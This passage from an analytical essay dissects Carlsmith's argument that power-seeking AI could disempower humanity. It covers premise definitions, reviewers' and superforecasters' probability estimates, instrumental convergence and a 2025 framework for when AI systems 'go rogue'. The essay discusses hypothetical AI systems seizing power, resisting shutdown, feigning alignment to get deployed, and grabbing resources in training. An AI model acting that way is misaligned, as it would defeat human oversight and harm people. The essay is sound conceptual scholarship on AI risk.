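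The second line is an ordinary factual claim, and premise 3 doesn't establish it. A system can be easy to build and attractive to deploy without anyone deploying it. Premise 4 also requires the power-seeking to be high-impact, which the definition doesn't guarantee. And since all six premises concern the period up to 2070, the system has to receive the bad input by then. A system that is deployed in 2069 and first seeks power in 2075 would be practically PS-misaligned, but it wouldn't make premise 4 true.

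The probabilities divide up in the same way. Write "deployed" for the claim that someone deploys at least one practically PS-misaligned APS system before 2070. Then:

P(4 | 1 to 3) = P(deployed | 1 to 3) × P(high-impact by 2070 | deployed, 1 to 3)

There is no separate factor for whether the deployed systems seek power at all, because it would be 100%. Carlsmith gives the left-hand side 65% and doesn't split it further. Neither factor can exceed 100%, so each must be at least 65%. For example, he might think deployment is 90% likely and high impact is 72% likely given deployment, which multiply to about 65%.

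Deployment needs its own argument, and Carlsmith devotes a section of his report to it. He writes that if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would avoid flying rather than die in crashes all the time. Likewise, if nobody can get a house-cleaning robot's objectives right, he expects few sales of such robots rather than many cats killed by them. He also notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly, so companies have strong reasons to keep dangerous products off the market.

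He answers that the worrying systems would be useful and behave well in testing. He compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimps design vaccines and win elections for their clients in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of either. Scientists could keep them in a laboratory at first, but during a pandemic, or if a rival was already using chimps of its own, someone would probably give them more influence over the outside world. This is a plausible account of how people behave under pressure, but it could be wrong. Carlsmith acknowledges this, pointing out that drug companies also compete hard without racing to the bottom on safety.

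Because the definition concerns what a system *tries* to do, it also determines which premise a safety measure bears on. Suppose the warehouse company installs an alarm. If the alarm makes a lockout so unlikely to succeed that the system never attempts one, the system is practically PS-aligned, and alarms of this kind are a reason to doubt premise 3. If the system attempts the lockout and the alarm lets the managers retake control within a minute, the system is practically PS-misaligned, and the alarm is a reason to doubt premise 4. Anyone assigning probabilities to the premises has to distinguish these cases, even though the boxes go out on time in both.

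### Where Carlsmith puts his doubts

Carlsmith gives three main reasons for the 35% chance that premise 4 is false. He expects a good number of "warning shots", in which weaker systems seek power and people notice and stop them, so premise 4 requires the world to respond inadequately to these warnings. He thinks the systems might have limited capabilities or short time horizons, which would limit the damage. He also thinks failures costing trillions of dollars would be major mistakes that companies, regulators and others acting in their own interest would work to prevent.

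None of these is a reason to doubt that practically PS-misaligned systems seek power. Warning shots are themselves cases of misaligned power-seeking, so anyone who expects them already accepts that some systems will try. Limited capabilities affect how far the attempts get, and incentives affect whether anyone deploys the systems or how quickly people intervene. So Carlsmith's reasons match the derivation, since they concern only the two things his definition leaves open, and not whether the systems seek power, which it settles.

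Carlsmith's doubts about power-seeking itself appear under premise 3, which he gives only 40%. He thinks it might not be "that hard" to remove many tendencies towards misaligned power-seeking, for instance because training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking may be quite effective. He is also unsure how often a system that would seek power would look attractive to deploy. The system could pretend to be more aligned than it is, but he calls this a fairly specific behaviour, since the system must care enough about the future to want to be deployed and must also avoid getting caught.

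A sceptic who thinks that AI systems will often have bad objectives but will rarely seek power should also give premise 3 a low probability. By Carlsmith's definition, systems that don't seek power are practically PS-aligned however bad their objectives are in other ways, so the sceptic thinks practically PS-aligned systems are fairly easy to build. Whether the sceptic is right depends largely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that power is useful for so many goals that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue it.

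Carlsmith himself talks about removing *many* tendencies towards misaligned power-seeking, but by his definition a system is practically PS-aligned only if it has no such tendency that its actual inputs would trigger. If nine-tenths of the lapses were removed from the one-in-a-million system described earlier, it would still have only a 37% chance of getting through ten million inputs without a lapse. So his 40% may partly reflect a looser standard than the one in his premise, one that counts only the more serious attempts to gain power. If so, he has given premise 3 a lower probability than his definition warrants, and some of his doubt about severity belongs in premise 4.

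He also raises regulation and the time horizon of a system's objectives under both premises. Under premise 3, he mentions that fear of regulation, liability and public backlash would make doubtful systems less attractive to deploy. Raising a consideration under both premises can be legitimate. A system that plans only an hour ahead may never seek power, which bears on premise 3, or it may gain some and do little with it, which bears on premise 4. Regulators can likewise make a product unattractive to launch or force its owner to switch it off later. But it takes some care not to count the same doubt twice.

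The appendix to his report gives some idea of how much incentives matter to premise 3. In the three-premise version of the argument, Carlsmith lowers the figure for this premise from 40% to 35%, because he no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems, and without them it is harder for a system to be attractive enough to deploy. He gives such incentives an 80% chance, so the two figures together imply that he would put premise 3 at only about 15% if the incentives were weak:

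0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35

So a reader who skips the clause about superficial attractiveness, and takes premise 3 to mean only that alignment is difficult, is likely to assign the premise too high a probability.

### Is the damage part of the definition?

A critic could go further and claim that by "misaligned" Carlsmith simply means that a system would seek power in high-impact ways. Both "seek power" and "high-impact" in premise 4 would then be true of these systems by definition, and the premise would add only the claim that someone deploys the systems described in premise 3. Most of what looks like a forecast of disaster would follow from the description of the systems.

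The full text rules this out. Carlsmith says that not all misaligned power-seeking is particularly harmful or worrying, even when an APS system does it, and adds that he is "not going to try to narrow down any further". His example, which he credits to Ben Garfinkel, is a robotic police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does as humans tell it. (This is misaligned behaviour only if the fault is in the robot's objectives, for example if they give too much weight to making arrests. Mistaking one face for another would be a failure of competence.) He also imagines a brilliant hacker who writes badly and seeks power through journalism, and so isn't using the skill that would make him dangerous.

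In the robot example, premise 4 could fail even after a practically PS-misaligned system is deployed. Suppose each wrongful arrest does $50,000 of damage, including the lawsuit. The damage would reach $1 trillion only after 20 million wrongful arrests, and the city would presumably stop using the robots before then. The robots would still be practically PS-misaligned, so premise 4 doesn't follow from the definition of practical PS-misalignment.

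Carlsmith also decided against building something like catastrophe into his terms. In a footnote about what to call the behaviour he has in mind, he rejects "catastrophic" as both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because catastrophic behaviour needn't involve seeking power or grow worse in the way power-seeking does. It is too narrow because some of the power-seeking he cares about wouldn't be catastrophic on its own, especially before deployment or in a world where no single AI system dominates.

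If he had adopted the critic's definition, the burden would have moved to premise 3, which would have become the claim that it is much harder to build systems that *don't* seek power on an enormous scale than to build attractive ones that do. Fewer people should believe this than the premise he wrote, and he couldn't simply have kept his 40% for it. The severe senses of "misaligned" had the same effect in the argument from misalignment, where a stronger definition made it easier to establish disempowerment but harder to establish deployment.

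The $1 trillion threshold is in 2021 dollars. For comparison, Carlsmith cites estimates of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster, which would fall short of the threshold, and about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States, which would exceed it. He introduces the figure with the word "say", so it illustrates high impact rather than strictly defining it.

The trillion-dollar threshold is also an imperfect measure. Carlsmith thinks that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment because open power-seeking isn't yet worth the risk. Such a system could quietly make itself indispensable, or copy itself onto thousands of machines, without doing much damage that could be measured in dollars. Most people would call that high-impact. A forecaster who takes the threshold literally should therefore give premise 4 a somewhat lower probability than one who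 takes it as a rough indication of scale.

### Shorter versions of the argument

Most people who have heard of Carlsmith's argument have probably encountered a shorter version, and power-seeking first appears at different points in different versions.

In the abstract of his report, premise 3 contrasts only "aligned" and "misaligned" systems, so power first appears in premise 4, where some of the misaligned systems "will seek power over humans in high-impact ways". Premise 4 therefore combines two claims that the full version separates, that misaligned systems will seek power and that their power-seeking will be high-impact. It also omits the word "deployed", although undeployed systems could less easily cause a trillion dollars of damage.

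A reader might be sure that developers will struggle to give AI systems the right objectives, but doubt that the faulty systems will care about power. If she uses the abstract's wording, she should assign premise 3 a high probability and premise 4 a low one. Under the full wording, she should assign premise 3 a low probability. Premise 4 can then be fairly high, because she has to assume that premise 3 is true, and therefore that power-seeking systems are the easy ones to build. Both methods are sound, and they could give her the same overall probability.

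Her total will be wrong if she mixes the two wordings. If she answers premise 3 from the abstract and premise 4 from the full text, she gives two high numbers, and the total leaves out her doubt about power-seeking. If she does the reverse, she gives two low numbers and counts the doubt twice. She would have no reason to suspect either mistake, since each answer is reasonable for the wording she had in mind.

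Carlsmith words premise 3 differently again near the end of the report, where he assigns his probabilities. There it is about systems that would be "practically PS-aligned" or "practically PS-misaligned" if deployed. This means the same as the full version, but only the letters "PS" now refer to power. A reader who has forgotten what they stand for may read only "misaligned", which is the abstract's wording.

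Other people's summaries can blur the argument further. In the Alignment Newsletter (2021), the researcher Rohin Shah defines Carlsmith's terms correctly but then states the core argument as the claim that APS systems will be "practically PS-misaligned, to an extent that causes an existential catastrophe".

By Shah's own definition, a system is practically PS-misaligned if it seeks power on at least one of its actual inputs, and not otherwise. One such system can be worse than another because it seeks power more often or seeks more of it. But the phrase "to an extent that causes" treats the catastrophe as a degree of misalignment. It makes how misaligned a system is depend on whether anyone deploys it, whether its power-seeking does great damage, whether people stop it, and whether losing would ruin humanity's future. Someone who knew the argument only from that sentence could reasonably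 complain that it defines misalignment as the thing that destroys us.

To be fair to Shah, he is compressing a long report into a few paragraphs, and he goes on to say that Carlsmith breaks the argument into six claims. He also estimated the six probabilities himself before looking at Carlsmith's, and arrived at 3% overall. In the Alignment Newsletter he adds that he probably underestimated premise 4 and would now say something more like 4%. If the whole change came from that premise, he raised his estimate for it by about a third. He doesn't explain what he had missed. He may have been too hopeful about how the world would respond to early failures, or he may have first read the premise as being about whether misaligned systems would seek power at all.

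### How reviewers and forecasters answered

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft of Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for the premises. Twelve agreed to publish their reviews, and an academic economist also took part but declined to publish. The reviewers had the full draft, not just the abstract, and the standard form completed in Aschenbrenner (2021), *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked them to read the report before answering, though it allowed short answers. Ten of the twelve gave a directly comparable figure for premise 3, and eleven gave one for premise 4.

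The table gives their figures, along with the main objection from each that is most relevant to these two premises. The last row gives the median answers of professional-standard forecasters who considered the report later.

| Reviewer | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Related objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | Correcting misbehaving systems should be relatively easy in most scenarios |
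| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | Doubts instrumental convergence as stated; selecting against power-seeking may be easy |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | There are many ways for suitable warning shots not to happen |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 80% | Humans aren't especially power-seeking |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 90% | The report underweights the problem of having many actors |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 63% | Warning shots should be a separate variable |
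| Nate Soares | 95%, without assuming strong incentives | No separate figure | Civilisation would respond incompetently |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 40% | Somewhat more optimistic about avoiding high-impact failures |
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | Wants a more positive argument for instrumental convergence |
| David Wallace | 30% | 95% | Building APS systems at all may require understanding their goals |
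| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 10% | Warning shots and feedback loops should prevent high-impact failures |
| Anonymous computer scientist | No figure | Over 80% | Warning shots might also come from human misuse |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | |
| Superforecasters (May 2023) | 58% | 25% | |

The reviewers' median is 57.5% for premise 3, well above Carlsmith's figure, and 65% for premise 4, the same as his. We can't conclude much from the medians of so few people with such a wide spread. Each reviewer's pair of estimates is more interesting, because it gives some indication of how they divided their doubt between the two premises.

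Garfinkel and Thorstad were the reviewers most openly sceptical about instrumental convergence, and they gave the two lowest probabilities for premise 3, which is where that doubt belongs under the full wording. Thorstad's figure of one in a thousand makes his overall estimate very low whatever he thought about the other premises. Both also gave premise 4 a lower probability than Carlsmith did, at 50% and 30%. They may have had separate reasons, such as confidence that companies would catch problems early, or they may have counted some of the same scepticism twice, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

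David Wallace's answers fit the definitions especially well. He suspected that engineers won't be able to build APS systems without understanding their goals, which is a reason to think safe systems won't be much harder to build than dangerous ones, so he gave only 30% to premise 3. Because he had already counted that doubt there, he gave 95% to premise 4. The anonymous software engineer did nearly the opposite, giving 80% to premise 3 and 10% to premise 4. The engineer cited optimism about warning shots and feedback loops, the sort of reason that Carlsmith himself puts under premise 4.

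Ben Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to the fact that humans aren't especially power-seeking. That seems like a reason to doubt premise 3, but Levinstein gave both premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Either he didn't think the point mattered much or other considerations outweighed it.

Nate Soares didn't give a figure for premise 4 because he doubted it was a useful step to estimate separately. As Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter, Soares thinks only a narrow range of AI capabilities would let misaligned systems do trillions of dollars of damage without also causing an existential catastrophe. He instead gave a 95% chance of existential catastrophe once practically PS-aligned systems are hard enough to build. Since such a catastrophe would surely do at least a trillion dollars of damage, he must put premise 4 at 95% or more. That disagreement is about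 the world, so no choice of definitions would remove it.

Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to give a very similar survey to 21 superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. They first answered separately in September 2022, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. The table shows the medians from a final round in May 2023.

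The superforecasters gave premise 3 a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and premise 4 a much lower one. Multiplying their medians for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) gives about 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Including premise 4 gives the chance of a trillion dollars of damage, and here the estimates are close, at about 10% for the superforecasters and 13.5% for Carlsmith.

The medians fit two explanations. Respondents may have thought alignment would be hard but trusted companies and governments to prevent very large failures. Or some of them may have read premise 3 as the abstract words it, agreed that faulty objectives will be difficult to avoid, and considered power-seeking only when they reached premise 4. That mistake was easy to make because the survey's question on premise 3 used the "PS-aligned" wording and didn't spell out that the systems would seek power.

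Their estimate for the whole argument doesn't settle it either. The superforecasters put the probability that all six premises are true at 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Counting one doubt under two premises would create a gap in that direction. But forecasters may also be reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, and the product of the medians needn't equal the median for the whole argument.

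At least one superforecaster did pay close attention to definitions. This person submitted different forecasts for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them for the published results. Good Judgment could have checked whether the others had noticed what "practically PS-misaligned" means by asking how likely such a system is to seek power in unintended ways at least once after deployment. Anyone who answered less than 100% would have been using a different definition.

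## Whether misaligned planners seek power by definition or as a matter of fact

A practically PS-misaligned system seeks power by definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether a system with faulty objectives will be practically PS-misaligned. Two remarks in Carlsmith's report seem to conflict on this question. He writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", and shortly afterwards that instrumental convergence, the thesis he bases on that usefulness, is "not a conceptual claim" but an empirical one.

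The remarks are compatible, because an agent doesn't necessarily do what would help it. Many people never buy a gym membership, for example, even though one would help them get fit.

### The informal case for instrumental convergence

Carlsmith's instrumental convergence claim is about APS systems that aren't fully aligned. He says that if some of a system's misaligned behaviour involves strategically aware planning in pursuit of problematic objectives, then in general and by default we should expect that it isn't fully PS-aligned either.

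This isn't enough to establish premise 3. Full PS-alignment covers even inputs the system will never receive. So even if instrumental convergence had no exceptions, someone would still have to show that the system will receive the dangerous inputs, or that designers will struggle to prevent this.

The argument for the thesis is that power helps an agent achieve its objectives, so an agent with problematic objectives has an incentive, other things equal, to gain it. A strategically aware agent can notice this incentive and act on it. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, since having more options makes it more likely that one of them leads to an outcome the agent prefers. He wonders whether "options-seeking" would be a less misleading name than "power-seeking".

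Bostrom, following Omohundro, listed things that would help in this way: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming better at thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. An agent with good objectives has reasons to want these things too, but as Carlsmith notes, good objectives can also specify which ways of getting these things are acceptable. For example, a hospital's scheduling system that needs more computing power might ask the IT department for it.

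He gives one experimental example, in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but gave neither team any direct reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to shut themselves in a room by moving blocks and locking them in place. The seekers learned to get in using a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room.

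The hiders had no obvious use for the ramp but took it because their opponents could use it, which makes this a simple example of taking power *away* from someone. But the rules of hide and seek set the teams against each other. Carlsmith adds that it isn't clear how much planning the players did, and that their trainers weren't trying to discourage them from seizing things. The experiment shows that training can produce resource-grabbing that nobody directly rewarded. It is much weaker evidence about systems whose developers penalise grabbing whenever they see it.

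### Helping an agent and moving it to act

Thorstad points out that Bostrom's own statement of instrumental convergence runs two claims together, and he gives each a name.

- Goal Realization: there are several values that would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: there are several values that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue.

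Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and says it implies Goal Pursuit. Thorstad finds that many later writers use the name "instrumental convergence" for Goal Realization alone, and then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows. He quotes Bales and colleagues, Dung, and Ngo and Bales as examples.

Dmitri Gallow makes nearly the same distinction but uses different names. *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk* reports that Gallow's "Convergent Instrumental Value Thesis" is that power is a useful subgoal across a relevant set of goals, and that his "Instrumental Convergence Thesis" adds that superintelligent agents will pursue such subgoals. The claim that instrumental convergence is true by definition may therefore be nearly right in Dung's terminology, but it is wrong in Gallow's. Carlsmith's version is about how systems behave, so it belongs with Gallow's stronger thesis and with Goal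 Pursuit.

Goal Realization comes close to being true by definition, because Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever is useful to many different agents with many different aims. Given that meaning, it would be very hard to describe a world in which power helps hardly anyone with anything. Researchers have also defined power formally and proved theorems about it.

But Goal Realization also requires that such things exist, which no definition can guarantee. A panacea is by definition a medicine that cures every disease, but no panacea exists. If every goal needed its own means, useless for anything else, nothing would count as power in Carlsmith's sense. In fact, money, energy, skilled labour and social influence are useful for many purposes, and Carlsmith says that we know this "empirically". Goal Realization therefore combines a near-tautology with a fact that nobody seriously disputes,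 which seems a fair reading of the "almost" in "almost by definition".

Goal Pursuit needs more, because agents have several goals at once and won't sacrifice all the others to any one of them. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

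Thorstad refuses to rob banks, but he still fits Goal Pursuit because he pursues money by going to work. His refusal shows that a person can pursue something useful without pursuing it by every available means. This matters most for what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the conclusion of the argument from misalignment, on which a wide range of agents would pursue such values so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most of us want some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and very few try to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is also because most people find the prospect of world domination rather unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

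A defender of the power-seeking argument can answer that a misaligned system might lack these scruples. That's true, and Carlsmith's thesis covers only systems whose objectives are already causing problems. But an agent can have one bad objective among many decent ones, so we can't infer from a flaw in its goals that it lacks every scruple.

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, finds the same gap in a paper by Herman Cappelen and colleagues, who argue that AI systems will have instrumental reasons to take power even at humanity's expense. Svarc replies that instrumental convergence doesn't establish how much power a system will pursue, or how it will weigh power against other things it values. A father needs some resources to care for his children, but it doesn't follow that he is always better off pursuing more, however much he has. Svarc thinks Cappelen and colleagues would need a much stronger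 claim, which Svarc calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power would be an AI system's best chance of achieving its *all-things-considered* goals, even if this destroys humanity.

Instrumental Power Risk, like Goal Realization, is a claim about what would help the system, but it is far from true by definition. The definition of power guarantees at most that power is useful when other things are equal, and they usually aren't when an agent would have to fight for it. For example, a father who works every weekend to get a promotion gains power but misses the football matches he wanted the money for.

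### A planner that never considers power

Carlsmith supports his claim that instrumental convergence is empirical by describing a case in which it fails. He returns to the electrical-grid system, now as an APS system that plans strategically to send electricity only to town A. Its model of the world is good enough to show that extra computing power would help, as would stopping the engineers from removing it, but the system never considers plans of that kind.

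Nothing in this story is contradictory, so misaligned strategic planners don't seek power by definition. Carlsmith thinks misaligned planners that don't seek power might exist one day. Developers will presumably train hard against the power-seeking they can see, and this could instil habits of thought that steer away from it, even if other bad behaviour survives. He says it would be "great news" if such systems proved easy to make.

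Carlsmith doubts that it will be so easy. The planning would have to be limited in one very specific way, and getting this right feels to him "like a delicate dance". To schedule the supply, for example, the grid system may need to predict when engineers will take it offline, how long they'll be and what will happen to town A in the meantime. It must make all of these predictions well without ever working out how to keep the engineers out. This is Carlsmith's impression rather than a finding, and he says that he is speaking "naively".

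A system could also evaluate plans for seizing power and reject them. In another version of the case, the grid system still has the objective of favouring town A, but any plan that involves unauthorised power-seeking scores very badly on the criteria it uses to choose. Carlsmith calls the line between not considering such plans and rating them as bad "blurry". He also thinks making a system with these criteria is about as hard as giving a system unproblematic objectives in general.

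The distinction matters more than this suggests, as Carlsmith shows in a footnote to *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). An honest employee may never have thought of embezzling from her company, and she would refuse if someone suggested it. A guiltless sociopath may never have thought of robbing his elderly neighbour, though it would suit him very well, and if someone suggested it he would probably do it. Relying on an AI system like the sociopath means relying on it to keep overlooking an option that would suit it, which Carlsmith finds more worrying than relying on one like the employee.

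In the report, Carlsmith considers another comparison with humans, which he credits to Ben Garfinkel. People very rarely consider plans that involve murder, perhaps because their upbringing taught them not to. If parents can do this, developers might manage something similar with AI systems. Carlsmith replies that murder hardly ever serves people's objectives anyway, since most people abhor it and have many other reasons not to do it, so they lose nothing by ignoring the option. He expects people to think of murder much more often when it does serve their objectives, as it might for a sociopath in a violent and lawless place. This is plausible, and criminologists could probably test it, but he cites no evidence for it.

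### Billion-dollar cheques

An older objection is that humans plan strategically but mostly don't seek much power. They want food, shelter and safety, and regard someone who wants to own everything as greedy. Carlsmith answers that people's lack of power-seeking has a lot to do with their circumstances. Most people have little reason to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the returns on the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

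This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that humans have no interest in power. It supports Goal Pursuit, since it suggests that people will take power when doing so is easy enough. But in Carlsmith's telling, nobody loses anything when the cheque changes hands. If the cheque were an old woman's life savings and she had just dropped it, plenty of people would run after her and give it back. The cheque and the bank robbery are both consistent with humans liking money, but they differ in what getting it does to other people. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns a kind of power that other people lose.

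Carlsmith doesn't think human restraint should reassure us much. He says human power-seeking is dangerous enough even with ethics, laws and other incentives to check it. One could reasonably add that a few very ambitious people have done enormous damage, and that premise 4 requires only some systems to be like them.

Others object that humans seek power because evolution often rewarded it, and that AI systems won't share this history. Carlsmith points out that some versions of this objection miss the argument, which is that power is useful for pursuing objectives whatever the agent's history, not that AI systems will seek power because humans do. He takes a stronger version more seriously, which is that AI developers may find it fairly easy to create systems that don't seek power, because they can try to and evolution never did. This is the same possibility as the planner that never considers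 power, and definitions can't settle it.

### Predictions built into the definitions

For instrumental convergence to be much use in forecasting, it has to support predictions about particular systems. Carlsmith sets out the form these would take. Suppose that:

- (a) a system would be planning in pursuit of problematic objectives in circumstance C;
- (b) seeking power in C would promote those objectives; and
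- (c) the models it plans with put it in a position to recognise this.

Then we should expect the system to seek power in C by default. He admits that he has tried to build "something like the validity of such predictions" into his definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness.

Carlsmith's report defines agentic planning without requiring any particular algorithm. A system qualifies if its internal processes resemble using a model of the world to choose actions that lead to favoured outcomes, closely enough to justify predicting its behaviour on that basis. He applies the same standard to strategic awareness. Roughly, the system's models should let it answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human could, and it must use those models when it plans.

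Similarly, a chess club might count someone as a competent player only if the other members can predict her moves by assuming that she wants to win and notices simple threats. By this standard, it is almost true by definition that a competent player will take an undefended queen when nothing stops her. If a visitor leaves the queen alone for no good reason, the members will conclude that she isn't competent, rather than that competent players sometimes ignore free queens. Their prediction about competent players is therefore extremely safe, but they can't apply it to the next visitor until they find out how well she plays.

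Carlsmith can't have made his own definitions quite this strict. In the grid case, (a), (b) and (c) all seem to hold, since the system is planning for a bad objective, power would promote that objective, and the system knows enough to see this. Yet the prediction fails, and he still calls the grid system an APS system. If his definitions had guaranteed the prediction, the grid system wouldn't have qualified, and instrumental convergence would have been a conceptual claim. The words "by default" and "something like" leave room for such exceptions, but they leave unclear how many there can be before the definitions no longer serve his purpose.

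A reader can define "agentic planner" loosely or strictly. Under the loose definition, a system counts if it plans in a broadly human way much of the time. This makes it easier to believe that companies will build agentic planners, but the argument then needs evidence that these planners will respond to the usefulness of power. Under the strict definition, only systems that respond in this way count. The step to power-seeking is then almost automatic, and the argument instead needs evidence for premises 1 and 2, which are about whether anyone will be able to build such systems and want to.

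Suppose a reader agrees with Carlsmith's 52% for premises 1 and 2 on the loose definition, and is 75% confident that the planners people build will respond to incentives as he predicts. Multiplying the two gives 39%. On the strict definition, she should lower her estimate for premises 1 and 2 to 39%, and can then treat the prediction as certain. She can't keep the 52% and also treat the prediction as certain, because she would be dropping her doubt about how planners behave without a reason.

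Carlsmith worries about almost exactly this mistake. He lists the concepts of planning and strategic awareness among his top candidates for how the argument might mislead, and says the predictions may not be warranted for sufficiently weak versions of them. Weak and strong senses of "misaligned" create a similar danger.

His report also gives reasons to be cautious about how readily real systems will meet a strict definition. In 2021, he was unsure whether systems like GPT-3, an early language model, or AlphaStar did any high-level planning, though people might have expected writing complex code or playing StarCraft to require it. He thinks claims of the form "humans do this task using that capability, so AI systems will need it too" have a poor track record.

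In another footnote, Carlsmith sketches a version of the argument that avoids the troublesome concepts of plans and objectives. He credits it to a discussion with Paul Christiano. Suppose that a system reliably brings about a certain kind of result in many complicated situations, and that there is good reason to think it will do so in a new one. If gaining power there would help bring about that result, we should expect the system to try to gain power.

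This version makes it clear that its main assumption isn't true by definition. Carlsmith says the argument depends heavily on the claim that the behaviour will generalise to C, and that this claim is weaker if developers trained the system to produce the outcome *without* visible power-seeking. Whether the claim holds depends on how far training against power-seeking in some situations carries over to others. The grid system example depended on the same question, but the word "planner" made it easier to overlook.

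### Carlsmith's 2025 conditions

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith says that people often leave instrumental convergence too vague, and he calls his own earlier report "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the details of an AI system's options and motivations. He asks what conditions must hold for a system to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in problematic and unintended ways, and sorts them into agency, motivation and incentives.

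Most of them aren't part of his earlier definitions. The table sets each condition beside what those definitions guarantee.

| Condition in the 2025 essay | Do the 2021 definitions guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| Agentic planning: the system can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out | Yes |
| Planning-driven behaviour: planning is what produces the behaviour in question | Not every time, since an agentic planner need not plan in all circumstances |
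| Execution coherence: the system sticks to its plan well enough to carry it out | Only partly, since its objectives can change with circumstances |
| Consideration of rogue options: at least one plan it considers involves going rogue | No, since strategic awareness requires only that it could recognise what power would do |
| Consequentialism: it cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world | More or less, since it chooses plans for their outcomes |
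| Adequate time horizon: it cares about results far enough ahead to get power and use it | No, since its objectives can be short-term |
| Incentives: going rogue is its best option overall, by its own standards | No |

Whether a system has reason to seek power depends partly on its time horizon. If it has ten minutes to finish a piece of code, hacking into a data centre might be useful in principle, but there isn't time. Carlsmith thinks many tasks we want AI systems to do are short enough not to encourage large-scale power-seeking, though running a company or managing a pension for years may encourage it.

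He spends most of the essay on incentives. His example is an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she'll have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life (her "satisfaction"), how much she wants the money on those terms ("ambition"), how much she objects to the lying and stealing ("inhibition"), and how much she dreads getting caught or otherwise failing ("failure aversion").

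Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI system would calculate expected values, but a rough formula shows how the pieces fit together. Let *p* be the chance of success, and let S, A, I and F stand for satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and failure aversion. Then going rogue is the better option if

*p* × (A − I) − (1 − *p*) × F > S

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the money is worth 100 to her, the wrongdoing subtracts 20, failure is worth −80 and her ordinary life is worth 10. If she has an even chance of success, the left-hand side is 0.5 × (100 − 20) − 0.5 × 80 = 0, which is less than 10, so she goes to work as usual. She would love to have $10 million, and it would help with nearly everything she wants, but she still has no overall reason to steal it.

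If her chance of success rises to 99%, the left-hand side becomes 0.99 × 80 − 0.01 × 80 = 78.4, and theft looks very attractive. But if she has strong principles, and the wrongdoing takes 95 rather than 20 off the value of success, the figure falls to 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 80 = 4.15, and she again chooses not to steal. This is roughly the position of Thorstad, who wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

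According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI risk simplifies the formula by imagining a superintelligent system that can take over the world very easily and in a great many ways. The system has little reason to fear failure because it is almost certain to succeed, and with so many routes available, it can probably find one that doesn't violate its inhibitions. F and I therefore drop out and *p* is close to 1, which leaves only A > S. The system only has to value having taken over slightly more than its best alternative.

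This explains how people came to move so quickly from "power is useful" to "the system will seize it". If a system gives up nothing and risks nothing by gaining power, other things really are close to equal, and the claim that power is useful other things equal, which is nearly true by definition, supports most of the inference. But the conclusion still depends on the factual assumptions that some system will be able to take over the world while giving up and risking almost nothing, and that it doesn't like the alternative just as much.

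*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith's 2024 forerunner of the essay, shows how much depends on this. He discusses Bostrom's example of an AI system that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. Carlsmith observes that the plan would look much less sensible if the attempt carried even a 1% risk that someone would shut the system down and destroy its paperclip. He also imagines someone who wants to make a paperclip and to spend the week with his family. Conquering the world would take a month of hacking and construction work, so he stays at home and accepts being slightly less sure that he has made the paperclip.

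Carlsmith concludes that AI developers are on course to build systems that satisfy the agency and motivation conditions, or something quite close to them, because they are trying to make systems that can do the work of good employees. He thinks existing systems already satisfy several of these conditions in at least a weak form, though it is harder to tell whether they consider rogue plans or look far enough ahead. He finds the case for the incentive conditions "much less clear", even for superintelligent systems.

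The essay also introduces a stipulation that "AI agents" means, by default, agents that satisfy the agency and motivation conditions, which it calls the dangerous type. A footnote relaxes this a little by allowing that such agents might not actively consider going rogue, provided they know enough about the world to do so. By this definition, AI agents plan, care about outcomes and look reasonably far ahead, but the definition doesn't include an incentive to seek power. "AI agents will seek power" therefore remains a claim that needs evidence.

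If *every* condition held, including the incentives, it would be close to true by definition that the system attempts to gain power. It would be considering a plan to do so, the plan would be the best one by its own standards, and its planning would control its behaviour. The system could then fail to seek power only by acting irrationally, which Carlsmith accepts AI systems can do, as humans can. This kind of nearly definitional step is harmless, because anyone who doubts the conclusion can say which condition they doubt.

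### Critics and readers

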